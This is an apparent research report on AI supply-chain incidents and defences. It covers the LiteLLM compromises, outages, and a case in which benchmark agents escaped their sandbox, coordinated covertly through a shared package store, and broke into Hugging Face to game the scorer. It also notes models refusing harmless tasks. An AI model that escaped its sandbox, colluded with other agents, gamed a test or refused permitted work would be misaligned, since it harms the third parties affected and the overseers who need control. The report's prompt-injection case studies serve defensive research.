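FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, or 88%, would have accepted the malicious versions. Of the rest, 209 required one exact safe version, and 74 set a maximum version that excluded the malicious ones.

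A smaller share of installs took the malicious versions than the 88% figure suggests. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious versions had about 780 (119,000 over 152 minutes). PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs took the newest release automatically. This share can be lower than 88% because many programmers keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package an application uses. A lock file overrides loose version rules in the packages the application depends on, but it doesn't protect someone who installs the same packages without one.

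These counts cover different things, so they can't be used to work out exactly how many machines pinning protected, but they do show that exposure depended on pinning. If two firms were using the same framework on the same morning, one could have been exposed while the other was protected by its lock file.

### The estimate of 2,500 organisations

CloudSEK estimates that the March campaign exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. It calls this "reconstructed exposure" and warns that the figures do not prove that attackers broke into every organisation or stole every credential. The company worked from data the attackers had collected, and a match between a captured file and an organisation means that the file probably came from that organisation's systems.

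Most of this exposure did not come from LiteLLM. CloudSEK's data also cover Trivy and KICS, a code-checking tool that the same group compromised. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had data in the collection before March 24, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built a malicious version of Trivy.

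At most 103 organisations in these records could therefore have been first exposed through LiteLLM. Others may have lost more data when LiteLLM was later compromised, and the records may not include everyone it affected. SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 items as captured files, not pipelines, and one pipeline can produce many files. Both companies sell security monitoring, and both present the totals under LiteLLM's name. It would be more accurate to attribute the totals to the Trivy campaign, which also reached LiteLLM.

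The clearest confirmed theft also came through Trivy. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, traced the compromise of a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy stage of the campaign. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

The stolen credentials were mostly ordinary. Of the 2,188 organisations, 1,001 had exposed login tokens and 321 had exposed Amazon cloud keys, compared with 157 with exposed OpenAI keys.

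### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

After the March compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and replaced its long-lived PyPI keys with short-lived ones. In October, an attacker took over that pipeline and used it to publish another malicious release. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the pipeline also signed the release. Checking the signature would have correctly shown that the package came from LiteLLM's own system.

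LiteLLM's root-cause analysis traces the attack to a mistake in May. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository on May 27. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI coding agents. Staff soon removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

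The attacker used it 136 days later, on October 10. The agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given their platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. A separate account with narrow permissions would have been enough. The owner's token gave the attacker control of all the project's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, and also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

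On October 21, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

Publishing a release normally required an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so that any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

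| From | To | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Public configuration file | Attacker | Credential theft (master key) |
| Agent platform | Attacker | Credential theft (owner's token) |
| Internal repositories | Attacker | Credential theft (two engineers' tokens) |
| Attacker, using the release pipeline | LiteLLM's releases on PyPI and Docker | Propagation |
| LiteLLM's releases | Users' machines | Automatic installation |
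| Users' machines | Attacker | Credential theft |

The route started with the owner's token, which connected the agent platform to LiteLLM. A map of software dependencies would not have shown this link, because the platform was not part of the LiteLLM package and LiteLLM's users did not depend on it. To work out a component's reach, an operator therefore needs to include every system its credentials give access to, as well as the systems that use its software.

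The malicious release reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and stayed there for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That is about 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March at a similar time of day. The rate may have been lower because more users had pinned their versions after the first attack, but the two counts come from different organisations and LiteLLM's overall use may have changed.

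Some users of the official Docker images were exposed this time. The attacker's release replaced the images behind labels such as "latest", which always point to a recent version, and the images behind those labels stayed infected until 14:20 UTC. LiteLLM's separate registry for paying customers was not affected, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's first report.

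As in March, the code ran whenever Python started, and it collected cloud credentials and other secrets. It also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) also reports a backdoor.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz described a known pattern in which criminals run AI services on a victim's account and the victim gets the bill. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

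### What stopped the releases spreading

The March malware was discovered because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until a developer's machine crashed. The developer traced the crash to LiteLLM. InfoQ (2026) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the releases 72 minutes after the first report. Meanwhile, FutureSearch recorded hundreds of bots flooding the public discussion on GitHub.

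In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the release 27 minutes after it appeared, according to a timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00 UTC, nearly an hour after that report. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, so about three quarters of the time it was available there came after the researcher's report. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images.

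Quarantine stopped new installations but left the stolen credentials valid. The October attacker was testing the stolen credentials after PyPI had withdrawn the release. SOCRadar found a broker offering data from the March campaign for sale on Telegram. Only the victims could end this part of the attack, by replacing every credential that an infected machine could read.

### What would have stopped them sooner

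Both attacks depended on a leak the owner already knew about. Aqua had 18 days between starting to replace its credentials and the attack on Trivy, and LiteLLM had over four months to cancel its master key. Finishing either job would have closed the route the attackers used.

Pinning Trivy to a verified copy would have kept the malicious scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline. Pinning it to a version label would not have been enough, because the attackers had moved the labels.

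A short delay before installing new releases would have protected users in both cases. PyPI recommends settings that ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. Even three hours would have been enough, because both malicious releases were gone from PyPI by then. But a delay helps only if someone finds the malware before it ends. In March, the malware was found because a machine installed the release immediately and crashed. Delays can also hold back urgent security fixes unless the installer exempts them.

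FutureSearch argues that short-lived publishing credentials, issued only to an approved pipeline, would have prevented the March attack. With such credentials, a stolen PyPI key would soon have stopped working. But the malicious scanner was already running inside LiteLLM's build system, so the attackers might have found a way to publish from there. The October attack showed that such credentials don't help once an attacker controls the approved pipeline.

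The office device would have stopped the October attacker from approving the release with an engineer's token. However, Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that rule too. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid leaving suspicious changes in the logs. This would have helped the attacker only if someone was watching the logs. The attacker had already switched off one protection by 11:08 UTC, and nobody intervened before the release went out half an hour later.

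### No evidence of altered answers

A compromised gateway could change the requests sent to a model or the answers it returns. LiteLLM, PyPI, FutureSearch, CloudSEK and SOCRadar described stolen secrets and hidden access, but none reported altered answers. The cases therefore do not support the idea that false model outputs cascade through real systems, which so far rests on experiments.

The investigators didn't rule out altered answers either. They were looking for malicious files, network connections and stolen credentials, and a few altered answers would leave little trace in any of these. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also lists remote code loading among the October backdoor's features, which could have let the attacker run other code later. But attackers who want money have an easier option, since they can use or sell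 a stolen key immediately.

In March, LiteLLM's popularity as a package mattered more than its role as an AI gateway. The malware took whatever secrets it found on a machine, so similar code in any equally popular package would have found most of the same ones. SOCRadar calls the incident the first large-scale demonstration that compromising an "AI control point" exposes the systems around it, but it also found that 95% of the organisations appeared before the LiteLLM releases, which undermines that claim. The October compromise is better evidence, because the malware read the gateway's database of provider keys and the attacker looked for AI models to use.

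For the firm with 20 applications, these are two separate risks. A pinned gateway would have kept working safely through both attacks. But if one of the firm's programmers had installed an agent framework without a lock file on either morning, the malware could have stolen every credential on the programmer's computer, including any that gave access to the gateway.

### Attacks that leave no public trace

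Both cases came to light partly because the attackers published their malware on a site where anyone could download and examine it. An intruder who breaks into one firm's gateway leaves no such evidence. *Off Guard* (Shriki and Cohen, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM servers reachable from the internet, which found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Anyone who found one of those servers could have used its provider keys, and the owner might have noticed only a larger bill.

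The sample is therefore biased towards attacks that are widespread, public and clumsy. It also can't show whether LiteLLM is less secure than its competitors, because LiteLLM's popularity makes it a more attractive target and means more people are likely to notice when something goes wrong.

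## Shared AI services that were broken into, went down or were withdrawn

In June 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's two most advanced models away from every customer within hours. A month later, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Attackers have also put malicious files on that site, and faults at Amazon and Cloudflare have cut off AI applications that were otherwise working. Because these services had real users, the incidents can show how much warning people got, what they could use instead and how long recovery took.

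### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts open models, datasets and small web applications called Spaces. An intruder who could alter any of these might harm everyone who used them afterwards.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks escaped from their isolated environment and looked for help on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face through the software that processes uploaded datasets, then used credentials they found there to extend their access.

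Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that the intruder had read a limited set of internal datasets, obtained several credentials used by its services and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. OpenAI's account, published in August, suggests a larger intrusion, in which the agents ran code on dozens of servers and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and Hugging Face's messaging system.

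Network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to Hugging Face's main database, but the agents reached a separate one behind the dataset service. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* bases this account on Hugging Face's later reconstruction and corrects OpenAI's initial statement that the agents had breached the production database.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published software was clean. Its fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches (quoted at length in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). However, OpenAI reports that a second group of its agents copied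 private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site.

The lack of tampering is weak evidence of what the agents could have done. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an intruder may have had write access even if no unauthorised package appeared. One agent had also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet, all with permission to change content.

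The outcome probably owes more to the agents' motive than to the site's defences. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Neither aim required altering a public model, but someone with the same access who wanted to plant a backdoor might have succeeded.

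Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and reasoning but did not check what Hugging Face had lost, so the account of the damage comes only from the two companies involved.

Hugging Face told its users about the attack three days after the last recorded action. It advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and promised to contact any affected customers directly. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI found out on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they were already cancelled.

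During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted an LLM to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face couldn't use them for this analysis even though the services were working normally. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

### A mistaken belief shared among the agents

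Unlike the LiteLLM compromises, the incident also provides a record of false content spreading between AI agents outside a planned experiment and contributing to harm elsewhere.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all fetched software from one internal package store and discovered they could leave messages in it. METR counted about 1,200 agents using the store as a message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

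Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They could have submitted those answers and passed. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do. The mistake spread on the board, where one agent passed it to a newcomer along with its research notes. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the nonexistent check, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

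The newcomer became a hub, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused after recognising that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

This was only partly a cascade. One model drove most of the attack, and copies of it that read the same description could have made the same mistake without exchanging any messages. No attacker planted the belief, and OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards. METR's proportions are rough because it had to rely on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the material. Still, a shared store that nobody regarded as a communication channel connected 1,200 agents that were meant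 to have no links between them.

### Malicious and impersonated models

An attacker can misuse Hugging Face without breaking into it, because anyone can open an account. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes how a security researcher registered an unverified organisation under a real company's name. Employees of that company mistook the account for the official one and joined. A company could therefore lose control of its models before any customer downloaded them. This demonstration shows that the trick works on real employees, but not how often criminals use it.

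Counts of suspicious files are easier to find than reports of confirmed victims. In April 2025, Protect AI, a security company that scans files on Hugging Face, reported that it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of these may not be attacks, because a scanner also flags files that merely could run code when someone opens them. Earlier that year, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models containing working malicious code that the site's scanner had missed. Hugging Face removed them within a day. ReversingLabs thought they were probably a trial of the technique and did not report any victims.

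These scans look for hidden programs, so they reveal almost nothing about backdoors in a model's weights. There appears to be no public case of investigators tracing harm at a company to altered weights from a model repository, but few companies could detect such tampering.

### Outages

On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia. According to Amazon's post-mortem, the database outage lasted just under three hours. However, the system that starts new virtual servers relied on that database and could not handle the backlog when the database returned. Server launches did not return to normal until about 14 hours after the fault began. The AI search service Perplexity was among the applications that went down.

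The backlog resembles the overloads in Motter and Lai's model. The outage continued after the original fault was repaired, which counting dependants would not have predicted.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage on November 18, 2025. A settings file doubled in size and crashed the software that read it on machines across the company's network. By Cloudflare's account, most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and everything was back to normal in just under six. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. A person who switched from one chatbot to the other that morning could have found both unavailable for the same reason, even though OpenAI and Anthropic appear as separate suppliers in market-share figures.

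Neither company's post-mortem shows how many customers switched to another provider. An application can switch only if the new provider doesn't depend on the part that failed, and the application's owner may not know which parts the two providers share.

A smaller outage preceded the Hugging Face break-in. On July 4, 2026, the agents used OpenAI's internal package store so heavily that it crashed. Staff opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. The agents had a new board by July 8.

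OpenAI noticed the loss of the store within a day, but agents had been leaving messages there since May 12. One team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs like this. The rebuild restored the service without addressing why the agents were misusing it.

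### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, but kept its other models running.

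The order was an export control letter from the Commerce Department to one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented, so customers had little reason to plan for it. They also had no advance sign from a wider government review. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official testified that no review by other agencies took place and that none was required.

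The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the model had found a method that unlocked its full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

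Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute to see when access would end. The requests began failing at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. He had read the company's statement and still had access at 9:01, so customers who saw the news promptly had about an hour's notice. The error message listed an older model, Opus 4.8, to use instead. Software can handle this kind of failure easily, because a program can detect the error and send the request elsewhere.

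Whether Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute depended on the task. *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the technology site ServeTheHome, describes a software project that the withdrawal "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at it. Such accounts are anecdotal, and there seem to be no figures for how many customers switched, waited or moved to another company.

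Automatic switching also created a legal risk, because a fallback list written to cope with outages might include a model that the company is no longer allowed to use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking model names, aliases, routing and fallback rules for any remaining use of the restricted models.

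Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, so its withdrawal was in one respect a mild test. Few customers could have built much on the model, and most had presumably been using something else a few days earlier. Losing a model after a year of use would be harder, and losing an embedding model harder still.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Mayer Brown describes an earlier authorisation for specific trusted partners, so some organisations may have regained access sooner. Other customers could do nothing to speed up the return of access. They also can't easily judge the risk of another withdrawal. *The Many Open Questions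 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | Warning to users | Possible substitute | Recovery | Harm beyond direct users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | None | Copies already downloaded | Rebuild servers, replace credentials | No known harm to people using its models |
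| Malicious models | None | A clean copy or another model | Delete the model, replace any stolen keys | No confirmed case in the examples above |
| AWS and Cloudflare outages | None | A service without the same dependency | About 14 and 6 hours | Yes, among users of AI applications |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About an hour | Older or competing models | Over 18 days | Not measured |

The withdrawal lasted far longer than either outage, but a prepared customer could have lost less working time to it. Suppose that in the firm with 20 applications, the 14 that share a base model had all used Fable 5, and the firm needed 2 hours to move them to Opus 4.8. The firm would have lost 28 application-hours, or about half that if it had started as soon as Anthropic published its statement. In a three-hour outage with no working substitute, it would have lost 42. If Opus 4.8 had not been a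 usable substitute during the withdrawal, the firm would have lost more than 6,000.

The time a service spends offline is a poor measure of the harm from a break-in. Hugging Face's users could still download models while the agents were inside its systems. If the agents had altered a model, the uninterrupted service would have helped the altered copy spread.

The break-in also crossed between organisations in a way that a map of suppliers would not show. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base. The customer did not supply Hugging Face or take part in OpenAI's test, but its application was reachable from the internet and had a flaw that the agents could exploit.

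## Designs that limit what a compromised component can reach

During the break-in at Hugging Face, network restrictions kept the agents out of the company's main database after they had entered its systems. Designs like this are meant to limit what attackers can reach once they get in. The older ones, such as pinning and signing, come from ordinary software security, while newer ones control how text moves between models. All of them add delay, use more computing or leave some tasks unfinished, and some add a new hub.

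### Pinned versions and delayed updates

Besides keeping out malicious new releases, pinning can keep a reviewed tool from changing after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration with a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an agent. The skill's script was harmless when users reviewed it, but it named a dependency without specifying a version. The dependency's author could later publish a malicious version, which the agent would fetch the next time it ran the script. No review at installation could have found the malicious code, because it did not exist yet. Pinning the dependency would have prevented this attack with almost no effort.

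Pinning only the packages that a project itself names, its direct dependencies, does much less. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. Pinning every direct dependency reduced the average number of dependencies that could update automatically from 432 to 428, because most were dependencies of other packages. Exposure to known vulnerabilities rose by about a quarter, assuming developers never updated anything by hand.

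In projects with more than 498 dependencies, pinning dependency versions increased exposure to malicious updates. If a pinned version conflicts with the version another package needs, npm installs both, and the extra copy can bring in more unpinned packages. About 26% of the GitHub projects studied were that large.

The title is an overstatement, because a lock file also freezes indirect dependencies. However, a package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it.

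He and colleagues also simulated a defence in which 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and checked every update. This cut the average spread of an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages by nearly 30%. The reduction would reach 75% if npm allowed packages to pass on their pinned versions. Both figures depend on the 100 maintainers reviewing updates immediately and never missing an attack, so real gains would be smaller.

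Update delays are easier to adopt. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, except for security fixes (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Few projects had chosen a delay before then. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects, and most of the delays were seven days.

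Estimates of how long malicious releases last differ widely. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a count in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week, and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives examples that lasted hours. He et al. cite an average of 209 days before removal. The short figures come from widely reported attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch, while the long average probably includes obscure ones. A three-day delay therefore protects better against a compromised hub than against a compromised package that few people use. As GitHub acknowledges, it does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

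*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and get hacked. The March compromise of LiteLLM supports this, because a crash on a developer's machine revealed it. But security companies can also examine a new release without running it on a machine that holds real keys. If they find most attacks this way, a delay can protect everyone.

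### Signatures and records of origin

To sign a file, a publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and signs the hash with a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the user computes the hash again and checks it against the signature, which reveals any change made in transit. A record of origin also shows which source code and build system produced the file.

Requiring the official pipeline's signature on each release stops an attacker who bypasses the pipeline, but not one who controls it. This check would have rejected the LiteLLM releases that attackers uploaded directly in March, but not the October malware, which the pipeline itself signed.

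The same thing happened to TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for records of origin, reports that 84 malicious packages carried valid records naming the correct repository and build process. The records were accurate, but the attackers' code had run on the build machine and taken a short-lived publishing token from its memory.

Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, claims in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that publishing without stored keys "eliminates the attack vector entirely", but that method did not stop this attack.

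Signing is less established for models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA uses a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation to sign the models in its catalogue. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users have to check the signatures themselves when they download a model.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through templates and settings files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

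Verifying a model's weights takes more computation as the model grows. Files can exceed a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to check them at every stage. Any change to the weights also requires a new signature, so a compressed copy from a repackager carries at best the repackager's signature, not the original developer's. Signatures also don't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights when the publisher signed them.

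### Separate keys and isolated execution

A firm can give each application its own key, limit the key to what that application needs, and make it expire soon. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* similarly advises people who publish software to use a separate token for each library and have it expire within a week or a month.

The master key behind LiteLLM's October compromise still worked after 136 days, so making keys expire after a month would have stopped that attacker. Expiry would not stop an attacker who acts quickly, though. The LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours, and TanStack's attackers used their token during the build. Limiting what a key can do is more dependable, because even an attacker who uses it immediately gets access to only one application.

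Isolated execution gives each program its own files, memory and network rules, so an attacker who takes over one cannot simply read the others' secrets. Known failures came through resources the isolated programs still shared. TanStack's attackers got in through a cache of files from earlier builds, and OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared package store. Isolation also adds environments to set up and maintain, but few figures exist for this overhead in AI pipelines.

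### Splitting the gateway

The firm with 20 applications could replace its one gateway with four, each serving five applications. Suppose each gateway has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, independently of the others.

The expected number of exposed applications is 0.4 a year whether one gateway serves all 20 (20 × 0.02) or four gateways serve five each (4 × 5 × 0.02). With four gateways, the chance of at least one incident in a year rises from 2% to 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴), but the chance of exposing all 20 applications falls from 2% to about one in six million (0.02⁴).

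That last figure holds only if the gateways are compromised independently. If all four run the same package and every attack comes through it, they are all compromised together, and the chance of that is 2% again. The third row below is calculated on the assumption that an attack through the shared package has a 1% yearly chance and the rest of each gateway's 2% is independent.

| Design | Expected applications exposed | Chance of any incident | Chance of losing all 20 |
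|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |
| Four, independent | 0.4 | 7.8% | About 1 in 6 million |
| Four, about half the risk shared | 0.4 | 4.9% | 1% |
| Four, all the risk shared | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

Splitting the gateway into four is worthwhile if losing everything at once would be much worse than four smaller losses. If investigation accounts for most of the cost of even a small incident, the firm is better off with one gateway. Each of the four gateways also needs its own provider keys. Otherwise, an attacker who breaks into one could use keys that serve all 20 applications.

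### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. Some defences filter or mark suspicious text, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, instead limits what the hidden instructions can do.

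Suppose an employee asks the travel assistant to email a hotel shortlist to a manager, and one hotel's web page contains an instruction to send the firm's travel records to a stranger. CaMeL, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, would handle the request in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the web pages, and writes a program that searches for hotels, makes a shortlist and emails it to the manager.
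2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the pages and extracts names and prices.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the firm's rules before each action.

The hidden instruction might spoil the shortlist, but it cannot add a second email, because the planning model never reads it.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one agent fetched job applicants' records that contained a planted instruction. The managing agent included a summary of the records in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the data to an outside address.

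Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested it on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
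|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Fable 5 refused 52 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks, and its completion rates exclude these tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent already cut attack success to 0.5% or less for every model.

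Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest, but the total loss is large for most of these models. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by 21 percentage points with multi-CaMeL, although none of the attacks had worked on it without the defense. The reason to use multi-CaMeL with GPT-5.5 is therefore to protect against attacks the test didn't include, and participants in a large public competition did find successful attacks against every leading model tested.

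Many tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step when a search result showed that one was needed. In *SPA* (2026), planning in advance limited successful attacks to four of 949 (0.4%). Adding rules about where untrusted data could go stopped those four, but also cut task completion from 53% to 29%.

Attackers can also exploit choices already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. A fake button on a web page, for example, can lead an agent to take a dangerous path that its own program allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a successor called COBRA, which completed 11 of 18 browser tasks with up to five attempts at each. Planning took an average of 73,000 tokens per task, and a smaller model that read the screen used another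 258,000.

CaMeL's interpreter has gaps too. It can label a value as trusted even when untrusted text determined it, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows how this can leak information. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, and its guarantee covers only teams in which each agent has a single manager, not agents that share a memory or communicate as peers.

### Screening messages between agents

Xie and colleagues, whose disguised messages corrupted most of the teams they tested, also built a defence that checks messages between agents. It works as follows:

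1. An LLM splits each message into separate claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those already confirmed. A claim can follow from them, contradict them or do neither.
3. If any claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
4. Uncertain claims go through with a warning label in the lightest mode. The balanced mode first checks those from hubs, such as agents that combine or summarise others' work, and the strict mode checks them all.
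5. The layer puts the approved claims back together and sends the message on.

The researchers compared the three modes with agents that reviewed their own messages, a guard that judged whole messages (AGrail) and a guard that checked which agent could act next:

| Defence | No error in final product | Usable product without the error | Tokens per usable product | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
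| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Screening, lightest | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The paper's main claim is that screening prevented infection of the final product in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the lightest mode's average, and a third of those runs used plainly worded false claims, which seldom worked even without a defence. The three modes averaged 86%, 90% and 93% against disguised messages alone. The worst result was 58%, for a LangGraph team in the lightest mode.

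Concentrating checks on hubs gave almost the same protection as the strict mode and used nearly half fewer tokens, but the benefit depended on the topology. In the LangGraph star, checking the hub raised protection against one kind of disguised message from 58% to 86%. In the AutoGen mesh, which has no hub, the balanced mode used about as many tokens as the lightest mode and gave no better protection.

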